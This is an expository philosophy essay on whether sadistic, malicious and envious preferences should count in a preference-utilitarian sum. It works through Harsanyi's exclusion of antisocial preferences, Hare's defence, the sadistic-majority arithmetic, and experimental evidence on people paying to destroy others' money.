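# Should sadistic, malicious and envious preferences count in a utilitarian sum?

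## What does it mean to count or exclude a malicious preference?

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total, with each person's preferences counting equally. If ten people on a street want a bench and two mildly object, a preference utilitarian would build the bench. The founders of utilitarianism added up pleasure and pain instead of satisfied preferences.

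Some people want others to suffer, to fail or to have less. A theory that adds up whatever people want seems bound to include these wishes. John Harsanyi, the economist who introduced preference utilitarianism in 1977, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which he called antisocial. Other utilitarians count them like any other preference. An intermediate position gives them some weight, but less than their full strength.

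### Utility and the sum

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi explains that writers have used "utility" in two senses. The early utilitarians meant an amount of happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain in a life. Modern economists mean a number that represents a person's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show how such numbers are assigned. Suppose someone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. The banana gets 1 and the coconut gets 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a coin toss between a banana and a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If she is indifferent between the strawberry and a one-in-ten chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, the strawberry gets 0.1.

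The choice between the two meanings matters for ill will. A man who wants his enemy ruined wants the ruin itself, so on the preference reading his wish comes true when the enemy goes under, even if the news never reaches him. (Whether that does him any good is a separate question, about what well-being is.)

Adding utilities across people also requires a common unit, because a scale that runs from Ann's coconut to Ann's banana doesn't show how much Ann's fruit matters compared with Bob's. With a common unit, if an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry 0.5 to Bob, giving each of them that fruit scores 1.1. Some economists have doubted that comparisons of this kind mean anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), suspects that they do, and that people's scales differ but not usually by very large factors. The examples below assume a common scale.

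A social welfare function is a rule that turns information about individuals into one ranking of outcomes for society. The utilitarian sum is one such rule, and ranking outcomes by how the worst-off person fares is another. Both are forms of welfarism, the view that outcomes should be ranked only by how well off each person is in them. The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, stresses that welfarism is broader than utilitarianism, since a welfarist may care how evenly utility is distributed as well as how much of it there is. But a welfarist can't care where the utility came from. If each person has the same level of utility in two outcomes, the outcomes rank equally, even if someone reached that level by eating well in one and by watching another person get hurt in the other. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this result.

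Under the more modest Pareto principle, one outcome is better for society than another if everyone prefers it. For example, if every household on a street prefers lamps to darkness, the lamps are better. Chang also sets out a stronger version, which requires only that one person prefers the outcome and nobody prefers the alternative. Neither version settles the typical case of malice, because the intended victim prefers to be left alone.

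Few preference utilitarians would count every preference as it stands. Harsanyi would count informed preferences, the ones a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than medicine A, so his informed preference is for A. Counting only informed preferences excludes some hostile wishes, such as a wish to harm someone because of a false rumour. Other hostile wishes would still count, because a man may know everything about his neighbour and still want her ruined.

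### Four reasons to want a shop closed

Suppose that Carl wants his neighbour Dora's grocery to close. Nothing in that wish, put so baldly, settles whether it is malicious.

Carl may be a rival who runs his own grocery and wants her customers. If a new factory down the road brought enough customers to fill both shops, he would no longer care whether hers stayed open. People who apply for the same job are rivals in the same way. Each wants the job, and the other's disappointment is a consequence of getting it.

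Carl may instead want Dora's building. He hopes she falls into debt, because an owner in debt sells cheaply. His plan depends on her loss, but he wants the loss only as a means. If Dora were prosperous and offered him the building at the same low price, he would take it and wish her well. Carl may be behaving badly, perhaps very badly, but he doesn't have a malicious preference.

Carl may also envy Dora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* collects definitions of envy as distress at not having some good that a rival has, and many philosophers add a desire that the rival lose it. Carl could long for a thriving shop, and feel pained at not having one, without envying Dora, as long as he didn't mind that she has hers. If he does envy her, the gap between them bothers him, and either her closing or his own success would end it. His envy therefore resembles malice but doesn't fit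 it neatly, because he wants her brought down only as one of two ways to stop being behind.

In the last case Carl simply wants Dora to do badly. This is a malicious preference: a preference that another person be worse off, held for its own sake. Nothing Carl gained for himself would satisfy it. Russell calls this attitude negative altruism and distinguishes it from ordinary greed. A greedy person will shrink someone else's share to enlarge his own, while a negative altruist is happier with the other's loss even when his own share stays the same.

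A sadistic preference is a malicious preference for another's suffering, which the holder enjoys. Carl would have one if he looked forward to seeing Dora in tears behind an empty counter. Psychologists use the word a little more loosely. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* covers both people who cause the pain they enjoy and people who only watch it. It cites survey samples in which around 7% of students reported mild, non-clinical forms, though the true share may be higher because few people like to admit to sadism. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* distinguishes schadenfreude, which is pleasure in another's distress, from everyday sadism, which is the disposition to enjoy causing it. The distinction matters less in a sum of preferences, because the onlooker and the tormentor may want the same outcome.

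Resentment requires a grievance. If Carl wants Dora's shop to close because he believes she cheated him over the lease, he resents her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats resentment as a moral emotion for this reason, and envy as one that involves no moral complaint of its own. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because envious people often find a grievance against the person they envy.

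"Spite" usually describes conduct. The psychologist David Marcus, whose definition appears in Literary Hub's *On Spite*, calls an act spiteful when a person harms both another and himself. Weaker definitions require only that he risks harm to himself, or that he gains nothing. Carl acts spitefully on the strict definition if he pays for a fence that hides Dora's window and also darkens his own kitchen. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that acts that harm both parties are rare in other animals and surprisingly common in humans. Economists can elicit such acts in experiments. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a game in which two players receive $10 each, and either may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. This kind of spite is useful as evidence of a player's preferences, because a player who burns the money spends his own to make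 the other lose and gets no money in return.

Indifference differs from malice in that an indifferent person gets nothing from the harm itself. An indifferent Carl would take Dora's last customer without thinking about how she will live, and over the years he may well do her more damage than a malicious neighbour who never acts.

### The coefficient of concern

A simple formula keeps these attitudes apart. For each person *i*,

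$$U_i = w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, w_j$$

Here $U_i$ is person *i*'s utility, and $w_i$ is his self-regarding welfare, meaning how well his own life goes, apart from his feelings about how others fare. His coefficient of concern for person *j*, $c_{ij}$, is the amount his utility changes for each additional unit of *j*'s self-regarding welfare. A loving parent has a large positive coefficient for her child, an indifferent man has a coefficient of zero, and a malicious man has a negative one.

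Russell gives the two-person version of this formula, and economists have used similar ones for decades. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) lists one that Ledyard proposed in 1994, in which a single number represents each player's attitude to everyone else, positive if he is altruistic and negative if he is spiteful. A separate coefficient for each pair of people is more realistic, since Carl can hate Dora and love his daughter. Some other versions can't represent ill will. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares a model with two free weights, one on a person's own payoff and one on the other's, with a model in which the two weights must add up to one. If the weight on oneself can't exceed one, the weight on the other person can't be negative, so the second model can describe a perfectly selfish person but not a malicious one.

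Carl's four reasons enter the formula in different places. His wish for Dora's customers or her building belongs in his own $w$, because his life would go better with them, and his coefficient for Dora can be zero. Malice makes the coefficient negative, and so does envy. Russell shows that a person who loses utility in proportion to the gap between himself and another behaves, mathematically, much like a person who wishes the other ill. The coefficient is a net figure, so a man who is fond of his neighbour but also envies her may have the same coefficient as a man who is only slightly fond of her.

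The formula also shows how strong a player's ill will must be for him to burn money in the money-burning game. If dollars are treated as welfare, a player who pays $1 to destroy $5 loses one unit and gains five times the strength of his ill will, so he burns the money whenever his coefficient is below −0.2.

The formula makes two simplifications. Carl's utility depends on Dora's self-regarding welfare rather than her whole utility, because her whole utility might depend on his, which would make the calculation circular. The formula also assumes that a person's own welfare can be cleanly separated from his feelings about others, which Russell acknowledges is in dispute. If anger at Dora's success keeps Carl awake, the anger falls outside his $w$ by definition, but it is less clear whether the lost sleep does.

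Now suppose Carl has two of the reasons at once, because he runs a rival grocery and can't stand Dora. While her shop is open, his self-regarding welfare is 10 and hers is 12. If it closes, his rises to 15 because he gets some of her customers, and hers drops to 4. His coefficient for her is −0.5, and hers for him is zero.

With the negative term, Carl's utility while the shop is open is 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 and Dora's is 12, for a total of 16. If the shop closes, his utility is 15 − 0.5 × 4 = 13 and hers is 4, for a total of 17, so closing gives the higher total. Without the negative term, the total is higher with the shop open, at 10 + 12 = 22 compared with 15 + 4 = 19. In the first calculation, closing the shop raises Carl's utility by nine points. Five of these come from extra trade, and the four that come from Dora's misfortune are enough to reverse the result.

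### Full, reduced and zero weight

A malicious preference can be given full, reduced or zero weight. With full weight, it counts as much as any other preference of the same strength. Among the philosophers Chang discusses, R. M. Hare and J. J. C. Smart defend this view. With reduced weight, it counts for less than other preferences but more than nothing. Chang finds a suggestion of this kind in Alvin Klevorick's work on the economics of crime, where the analyst may discount a criminal's gain. Harsanyi and Chang give malicious preferences zero weight, and Russell cautiously leans the same way for machines that act on human preferences. The three answers give the following results for Carl and Dora, using one half as an example of a reduced weight.

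| Weight on Carl's ill will | Coefficient used | Total, shop open | Total, shop closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.5 | 16 | 17 |
| One half | −0.25 | 19 | 18 |
| Zero | 0 | 22 | 19 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The shop stays open at any weight below three quarters, so in this case a moderate discount and complete exclusion lead to the same verdict. With other numbers, they could lead to different verdicts.

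The political theorist Robert Goodin uses the term "laundering preferences" for leaving out or correcting some preferences before adding them up. He calls a rule that excludes certain preferences an input filter. An output filter removes certain options whatever the total is. A law would do this if it gave Dora a right to trade that no number of hostile neighbours could override.

Exclusion can also be wider or narrower. Harsanyi's list excludes negative coefficients and keeps the positive ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all external preferences, meaning preferences about what goods and opportunities other people get. In Chang's account of Dworkin's main example, a white applicant may favour a law school that shuts out black students because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he has contempt for them, an external one. Dworkin's rule would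 exclude Carl's hatred, but also the hopes of Dora's sister, who wants the shop to do well for Dora's sake.

Whichever version a utilitarian adopts, giving a wish zero weight means leaving it out of the sum. It doesn't penalize anyone for having the wish or forbid them to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a "decent envier", who would not press a secret button to deprive his rival because he likes her, or because it would be a rotten thing to do. He has done nothing blameworthy, but a utilitarian who excludes envy would ignore his envious wish just as he ignores Carl's hatred. Carl's other interests still count in full, including his interest in Dora's customers, so zero weight can't guarantee that she keeps her shop. If closing it improved his own life by nine points instead of five, the totals at zero weight would be 22 with the shop open and 23 with it closed, and a utilitarian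 who ignored his hatred would still let it close.

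## Can enough sadists outweigh their victim?

Dora's misfortune was worth four points to Carl and cost her eight, so his hatred would not have been enough to close her shop without his extra trade. If three neighbours each hated her as much as Carl does, her misfortune would be worth twelve points to them in total. A utilitarian who counted their hatred in full would then close the shop even if nobody gained a customer.

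The sadistic majority is the same case with more people and weaker hatred. Each member gains a little from one person's suffering, and together they gain more than she loses. Bernard Williams put a case of this kind to utilitarians in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In the passage, which Chang quotes, most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that they find "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable, and someone proposes removing the minority. Williams thought a utilitarian calculation might well favour removal, especially if the minority was small and the prejudice severe. He asked whether the majority's discomfort should count at all.

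Williams's citizens needn't be malicious. They want the minority gone, but they might be content if it prospered abroad. Their aversion adds up across people just as malice does, and a utilitarian who excluded only malice would still have to count it. Dworkin's wider exclusion of external preferences would cover both.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* people each have a coefficient of concern of −0.01 toward one victim, and that she has no feelings about them either way. If her self-regarding welfare is $w_v$, the total utility of the crowd and the victim is

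$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i - 0.01\,w_v\right) + w_v \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + (1 - 0.01n)\,w_v$$

The term in brackets is the weight of the victim's welfare in the sum. It starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 with each person who joins the crowd. At *n* = 100 it reaches zero, and nothing that happens to her changes the total. Beyond 100 it is negative. With a crowd of 150 it is −0.5, so if she loses 10 units of welfare, each person in the crowd gains 0.1 and the total rises by 5.

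Utilitarians accept that many small gains can outweigh one large loss. They might build a road through one person's garden to save ten thousand drivers a minute a day, but they would regret the loss of the garden and would go around it if an equally good route existed. A crowd of 150 sadists, however, can't get its pleasure without the victim's suffering, because her suffering is what the crowd enjoys. Giving her a free painkiller would lower the total, so a utilitarian who counted malice in full would have to withhold it.

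The victim's weight turns negative whenever everyone else's coefficients toward her add up to less than −1, so the word "majority" is a little misleading. Two bitter enemies at −0.6 each are enough. A mother with a coefficient of 0.5, though, cancels out fifty of the mild sadists. In a population of a million, the average coefficient only has to fall below minus one millionth for the victim's weight to turn negative.

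If malice is given a reduced weight, it takes more malicious people to bring the victim's weight to zero. When the ill will of each of *n* people counts at a fraction *d* of its strength, the victim's weight becomes 1 − 0.01*dn*, which reaches zero at *n* = 100/*d*.

| Weight on malice (*d*) | Victim's weight with 150 sadists | Number of sadists at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 100 |
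| 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 1 | never |

Chang makes this point in a note on Dworkin, arguing that a liberal theory has to exclude such satisfactions entirely because, under any discount, some ratio of persecutors to victims would still make genocide raise the total. This holds only if the discount is fixed. A utilitarian could instead cap the combined weight of all the malice directed at one person at, say, half the weight of her own welfare, so that malice could never cancel more than half of it. But each sadist's wish would then count for less the more people shared it, and no preference utilitarian treats any other wish that way. It is also hard to see why malice should count only up to the cap.

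### Hare's defence and Harsanyi's reply

R. M. Hare accepted that malicious desires could outweigh their victims' suffering, but denied that this mattered much. In *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1982), he asks anyone making a moral decision to imagine occupying the position of each person affected, one after another in random order, and to choose what he would want overall. In each position he takes on that person's desires, corrected for ignorance and confusion, and gives them all equal weight, whoever has them and whatever they are for. Hare openly accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering this caused, others ought to satisfy it. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense.

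He gives three reasons why the utilitarian sum will go against a sadist in practice. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys. Sadists can often find substitute pleasures, or a cure. And letting a sadist have his way has enormous side-effects.

The first reason works well when there is one sadist and one victim, but not when there is a crowd of sadists. In the example above, the victim loses a hundred times as much as each sadist gains, yet the sadists' combined gain is still greater than her loss.

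John Harsanyi made this objection to Hare in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). His version doesn't require anyone to have a fantastic desire. Suppose that each of *n* persecutors gains *s* from a policy and each of *m* victims loses *h*. The policy raises the total if *ns* is greater than *mh*, or equivalently if *n*/*m* is greater than *h*/*s*. However small *s* is, a large enough ratio of persecutors to victims meets this condition, and Harsanyi wrote that then "the social-utility maximizing policy will be to kill all Jews." If each victim lost ten thousand times what each persecutor gained, fifty million persecutors would outweigh four thousand victims. Chang adds that, given the ethnic hatreds in the world, the necessary ratio isn't obviously fantastic, especially when there are very few victims.

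Harsanyi's ratio and the threshold of 100 rest on different assumptions about hatred. Harsanyi supposes that each persecutor gets a fixed satisfaction from the policy as a whole, so a large minority is safer than a small one. With coefficients of concern, a persecutor's satisfaction grows with every additional victim. A large minority is then no safer than a small one, because each victim's weight is 1 − 0.01*n* however many victims there are.

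Hare's appeal to substitutes handles a crowd better, because a harmless entertainment could in principle satisfy 150 people as easily as one. However, it suits a utilitarianism that counts pleasure better than one that counts preferences. A convincing fake might give sadists all the enjoyment they hoped for, but it would not satisfy their wish that this woman really suffer.

The side-effects are a stronger consideration, because unlike the victim's pain they can grow with the population. When a society hands people over to crowds, the amount of fear this causes depends on how the crowd chooses its victims. If it might pick anyone, millions of people will live in fear, which could easily outweigh the crowd's enjoyment. If it picks only members of a small and visible minority, as in Williams's example, the majority has little to fear.

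Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who hold that laws should be judged solely by their effects on people's welfare, similarly suggest in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2001) that other people's combined losses will exceed the sadist's gain. In terms of the formula, they expect the coefficients toward a victim to add up to more than −1 once everyone who would be distressed by her suffering is included. They also argue that a policy that goes against people's present tastes may change those tastes and so raise welfare in the long run. Hare, in his 1988 comments on his critics, also thought it better to push institutions toward abandoning harmful pleasures and to hope that people who now indulge in them would soon change.

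Chang grants that tastes might change and asks what would follow if they couldn't. Most of us would still oppose genocide in a country whose majority was incurably hostile. So the possibility of a cure can't be our main reason for opposing it. Chang finds it no more plausible to oppose genocide because the majority might be cured than because of the ratio of persecutors to victims.

### How common is ill will?

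Hare and his critics disagree partly about how many people want others to be worse off, and how strongly they want it. Economists have studied this factual question by letting people destroy each other's money. In these experiments, as in the game where a player pays $1 to burn $5, a higher price should deter everyone except those with stronger ill will.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, mostly at Warwick University. The 116 participants sat in groups of four, behind screens, and began by betting for money. In each group, the first two people in alphabetical order could bet more in each round and then received a gift. By the final stage they averaged about £11 each, and the other two about £6. Everyone could then pay between 2p and 25p per pound to "eliminate" any of the others' money. They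 decided once, anonymously, and could gain nothing by it. Even so, 62.5% of them destroyed some, and participants lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings.

Much of this destruction doesn't look like malice. Participants mostly destroyed more of the richest player's money than of the second richest's, and those who had received no gift considered whether the others deserved their money. Zizzo and Oswald mention envy and a concern for fairness as possible motives. They think that the favoured players were retaliating in advance, because they expected to lose money anyway. The researchers also found no correlation between the price of destroying money and the decision to do it, though they had assumed that a price of 25p in the pound would stop nearly all of it. If each person had a fixed coefficient, and these varied from person to person, fewer people should have burned money as the price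 rose.

In *Fear the evil eye*, Zizzo later changed the rules so that only one person's decisions, chosen at random at the end, took effect. That person could not lose money to anyone else. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings. Envy and fairness remained possible motives, since about three quarters of them seemed to care how money was divided among the other players.

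In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove the fairness motive too. They paid 40 students in Tilburg to fill in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's pay, at no cost or benefit to himself. Partners had the same expected earnings. When partners could see exactly what had been done to them, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In a second treatment, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, which made it hard for partners to tell who was responsible, and students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions. Students who could expect their partners to have earned more than they had were no more destructive than the rest.

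Because destruction was free, these choices don't measure how strong the ill will was. A student with a coefficient of −0.0001 would make the same choice as one who loathed his partner. The students also played the same partner for eight or ten rounds, and some may have chosen destruction because they expected their partner to do the same.

Later experimenters removed that fear by letting only one of the two players do damage. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews four such experiments, in which zero, 4%, 11% and 15.5% of people chose to do damage. In the experiment where nobody did, players could pay to wipe out a partner's accumulated earnings and disable him for the rest of the game. When both players had this power, the destruction rate rose to 77.8%. Much of what looks like spite in games where both players can do damage is therefore probably fear of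 the other player's spite.

The average across all types of game is higher. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases and took on average 20% of the maximum possible. But the studies include games of feud and sabotage as well as simple burning. In the games closest to those described above, people destroyed less often when it cost them something, and they treated outsiders more harshly.

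The best evidence about crowds comes from Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*. They offered 795 Slovak university students the chance to pay a small sum to reduce a stranger's reward. Of those who decided alone, 4% did so. Others were in groups of three, where one member's choice was picked at random and applied to the whole group, and nobody learned whose it was. Of these students, 13% chose to reduce the reward. The figure was 7% when group members could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to talk it over and agree. The researchers found the same difference between deciding alone and deciding in a group with hidden choices in a national sample of 4,243 adults.

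The large differences between the four figures are awkward for a preference utilitarian. The students' wishes presumably didn't change with the seating plan, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the differences to how responsible people felt. If so, scruples held back some of those who decided alone. The 13% may then be closer to the share who wanted the stranger to lose, and a sum of preferences includes such wishes even when people would be ashamed to act on them.

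In another experiment, with 3,349 adults, Bauer and colleagues added an option to help the stranger, and fewer people were destructive overall. They suggest that games in which people can only do harm may exaggerate how many want to. This matters because the formula includes everyone's goodwill as well as everyone's malice. Suppose 4% of a city's million people have a coefficient of −0.2 toward some stranger, for a total of −8,000. The other 960,000 would offset this if their coefficients averaged a little over 0.008. A person with that much goodwill would give up a penny only if it brought her about £1.20, and most people are surely kinder than that. So Hare was probably right about an ordinary stranger.

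He had much less reason to be confident about a stranger from a despised group. In an experiment described by Jeon and Mago, adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer when the target was Roma as when he belonged to their own group. In a study of more than 400 Americans, revealing the other person's politics made members of both parties more destructive. If a large population has even a slightly negative attitude toward a minority on average, its members are past the threshold. The Slovak study also somewhat supports Hare's hope that hostile tastes can change, because the discrimination almost vanished when the adolescents saw peaceful peers.

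These experiments involved only modest sums of money. Someone who would pay a dollar to cost a stranger five may still be horrified at the thought of hurting her. If so, a coefficient estimated from that choice would greatly overstate his malice toward her when the stakes are serious. The experiments show that mild ill will is fairly common, but they don't measure how many people would enjoy a persecution.

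### Close decisions

Chang asks whether racist preferences should count as a reason for segregation, homophobic ones as a reason for laws that discriminate against gay people, and xenophobic ones as a reason for limiting immigration, raising trade barriers or using force abroad. In each of these ordinary political questions, the other harms and benefits may be nearly equal, so even mild ill will could decide the outcome without an unrealistic number of people sharing it.

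Suppose a family would gain 20 units of welfare by moving to a town, while the extra traffic and crowding would lower the residents' welfare by a total of 15. The move raises the total by 5. But if some residents have a coefficient of −0.01 toward the family, each of them loses 0.2 units when the family gains 20, so 26 of them are enough to reverse the result. The threshold of 100 applies only when malice is the only thing weighing against the victim's welfare. Far fewer malicious people are needed when legitimate concerns, such as crowding, already offset most of the victim's gain.

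In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court accepted that the law may be unable to reach private prejudice, but said that the law could not give effect to it. This amounts to giving the prejudice of the family's neighbours zero weight.

Giving ill will a reduced weight helps somewhat in decisions like these. If the residents' ill will counted at a tenth of its strength, it would take 251 of them to keep the family out. That might be enough to protect the family in a small town, but it would not be in a city.

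### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare has a further defence, which doesn't depend on how common malice is. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the first, people follow general principles that they learned in childhood and can't break without great repugnance. They need them because in daily life they are short of time and information, and easily deceive themselves in their own favour. At the second, someone Hare compares to an archangel, with unlimited time and complete knowledge of the facts, adds up everyone's desires to work out the right answer to a particular case. The archangel also chooses the principles to teach at the first level, weighting each possible case by its probability.

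According to Hare, our horror at the sadistic majority belongs to the first, intuitive level of moral thinking. We learned to give a sadist's wishes no weight because doing so is nearly always right in real life. Hare thinks critics then apply this lesson to a case so contrived that no sensible educator would have prepared us for it. Smart also thought that sadism disgusts us because sadists in our universe invariably do harm.

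This might well explain where the intuition comes from, but Chang replies that it doesn't show the intuition is mistaken. If someone follows Hare's advice and thinks about the case slowly, with all the facts stipulated, and still finds that the pleasure of watching a torture gives no reason to permit one, they can't have been misled by haste or ignorance. Hare could insist that the old training is still producing the intuition, but he would need some independent reason to think so, since the same suspicion could apply to any moral conviction that survives reflection, including the conviction that everyone's interests matter equally.

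Williams raised a different difficulty for Smart, who had treated rules as rules of thumb that save time. Williams pointed out that once someone has noticed that a rule does more harm than good in a particular case, he has no reason left to follow it. Hare is better placed here because he denies that first-level principles are rules of thumb. A well-brought-up person may be unable to join the sadists even when he can see that the total would rise if he did. Hare regards him as a good man who has done the wrong thing, though some readers will feel that the man was right to refuse.

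Hare's two levels are more useful for close decisions than his critics allow. Officials who tried to weigh racial hostility against its victims' interests would often get the answer wrong, be tempted to flatter the majority, and might encourage the hostility by rewarding it. An archangel could well teach them to ignore it. Hare could therefore support the decision in *Palmore*, and a working rule that legislators give malice no weight, while holding that malice counts in full at the critical level. He and Harsanyi would then recommend the same thing in most real decisions.

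They would still disagree about what the archangel should do when there really are 150 sadists, no side-effects and no cure. Hare says the archangel should let the sadists have their way. The same argument supports the rest of Hare's theory. Someone who had to live all 151 lives, one after another, would have 150 that went slightly better and one that went much worse, and would come out 5 units ahead. To refuse, he would have to disregard what he wanted in 150 of those lives. Chang replies that giving equal weight to equal interests determines how to treat people whose interests are the same, but not whether enjoying another's pain is the kind of interest that counts. Harsanyi thought it wasn't, so he left it out of the sum.

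## Why did Harsanyi leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice?

Harsanyi's reason for leaving malice out of the sum would apply even to a single sadist, although he used crowds in his argument against Hare. He gave this reason in two paragraphs of *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), after arguing at greater length that a person's own preferences are the only test of what is good for him. Most of the difficulties in his view come from the tension between these two positions.

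### Correcting preferences and censoring them

Harsanyi called his starting point preference autonomy. He held that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He preferred this to two older kinds of utilitarianism. Hedonists counted only pleasure and pain, but someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend. G. E. Moore counted mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in philosophy or friendship. Harsanyi replied that people want other things too, and that it was hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

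Harsanyi counted only what he later called informed preferences. In 1977 he called them true preferences, in contrast to the manifest preferences that a person's behaviour reveals. That year's definition also required the person to be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

This condition removes some ill will that better information would not. A man enraged by what his brother said about him may have the facts right and still stop wanting his brother dead once he calms down. But a sadist can be calm. Someone who has spent a year planning a colleague's humiliation, and knows how much it will hurt, has made no factual mistake, and that knowledge is part of the attraction. Harsanyi accepted that antisocial preferences might well be true preferences in his sense.

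Harsanyi could have avoided this by stipulating that nobody who hates is in a fit state to choose, or by treating sadism as a compulsion. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he dismisses as spurious the preferences of neurotics who can't stop washing their hands, and some sadists may be like them. But if all malice were irrational by definition, rationality would include kindness, and other people's values would decide what a person "really" wanted. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to define someone's interests by our values rather than their own, and he couldn't imagine what an argument for doing so would look like.

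So he needed a separate step, which he named in a 1977 book that Chang quotes. A "corrected utility function" replaces a person's mistaken preferences. We may use one if we think he would approve of the correction once he knew about his mistakes and their likely consequences for him. A "censored utility function" leaves out his antisocial preferences, because an ideal observer would have no "moral sympathy" for them. Ron, the patient who asked for the wrong medicine, would approve of a doctor giving him the right one, but a sadist is unlikely to approve of having his preferences censored.

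With coefficients of concern, person *i*'s censored utility is

$$\hat U_i = w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \max(c_{ij}, 0)\, w_j$$

Negative coefficients become zero and positive ones stay as they are. (Because a coefficient is a net figure, this leaves in any envy that fondness outweighs. A stricter censor would take that out too.)

### The argument from goodwill

Harsanyi's case for censoring has four steps.

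1. Our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. No amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of sadism, ill will or malice.
3. A preference belongs in social utility only if it can give other people some obligation to help satisfy it.
4. So preferences of this kind don't belong in social utility.

He doesn't state the link between obligation and social utility, but a utilitarian has good reason to accept it, because act utilitarians think we ought to do whatever raises social utility most. If Carl's hatred of Dora counted in the sum, we ought to gratify it in some case where everything else was equal. If we never have even that much obligation, his hatred can't count in the sum.

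Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian. He thought people should follow the general rules that would maximize social utility if everyone followed them. He expected such rules to protect individual rights, partly because people are more willing to do useful things for one another when they can rely on promises. He still needed to exclude malice, because rule utilitarians maximize the same social utility as act utilitarians. If malicious preferences counted toward it, those of a large and hostile enough majority could in principle justify a rule that harms a minority, just as they could justify a single harmful act.

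The claim that all our commitments rest on goodwill is easier to dispute. Hare's theory starts from giving equal weight to equal interests, which someone can do out of fairness without feeling any sympathy. Harsanyi's own theory has other starting points, including rational choice and Kant's demand that moral rules apply to everyone alike. A reader who accepts utilitarianism on one of these grounds has no particular reason to agree that goodwill determines which preferences count.

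Harsanyi's claim that goodwill can't oblige us to assist malice looks like a moral intuition, and he distrusted such intuitions. Earlier in the essay, he observes that most people raised in slave-holding societies had a clear intuition that their society's practices were justified. Hare could ask why Harsanyi's intuition about sadists deserves more respect than theirs.

Perhaps Harsanyi's claim deserves more weight because it follows from what general goodwill is. Someone who wishes both Carl and Dora well can hope that Carl's grocery prospers without hoping that Dora loses anything. But they can't hope that Carl's malicious wish comes true, because he wishes only for Dora's loss, and sharing that wish would mean wishing her ill. On this reading, Harsanyi's claim doesn't depend on how his readers were brought up.

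This reasoning fits Carl's wish better than his enjoyment. Suppose he hears a false rumour that Dora's shop has failed and is cheerful all afternoon, while Dora is no worse off. A friend who wished them both well might be glad he was cheerful, even if she would prefer he had a different reason. Harsanyi could point out that Carl's wish hasn't come true, since people want real outcomes, not just the belief that they have happened. But Carl presumably also prefers a cheerful afternoon to a gloomy one. Satisfying that preference about his own experience hurts nobody, so the argument from goodwill gives no reason to ignore it.

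In *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* (1999), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore "non-affective" altruism and malice, meaning concern for how others fare that makes no difference to one's own happiness. Carl's cheerfulness would still count. This is a natural way to extend goodwill to everyone, but it would also count the pleasure of the 150 sadists, who really do enjoy the victim's suffering. To avoid this, Harsanyi has to exclude the enjoyment as well as the wish, at least where the suffering is real.

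It is also unclear whether Harsanyi has shown that malicious wishes count for nothing, or only that nobody has a duty to do harm because of them. Suppose Dora needs a painful operation and could have it in either of two rooms. It will hurt equally in both, and she doesn't mind who sees. One room has a window through which Carl, who would enjoy her pain, could watch. Whichever room the surgeon picks, nobody is hurting Dora out of malice. If Harsanyi has shown only that we needn't help Carl do harm, Carl's enjoyment could still break the tie in favor of the room with the window. If Carl's enjoyment lies outside social utility altogether, as Harsanyi concludes, it gives the surgeon no reason to prefer that room. His premise about hurting a third person doesn't establish this conclusion by itself, though readers who feel that Carl's pleasure is no reason to choose the window will agree with him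 anyway.

Harsanyi ends the argument by saying that utilitarian ethics makes all of us members of the same moral community. A person who shows ill will toward others is still a member, but "not with his whole personality." Harsanyi holds that the hostile part of him has no claim to a hearing when we define social utility.

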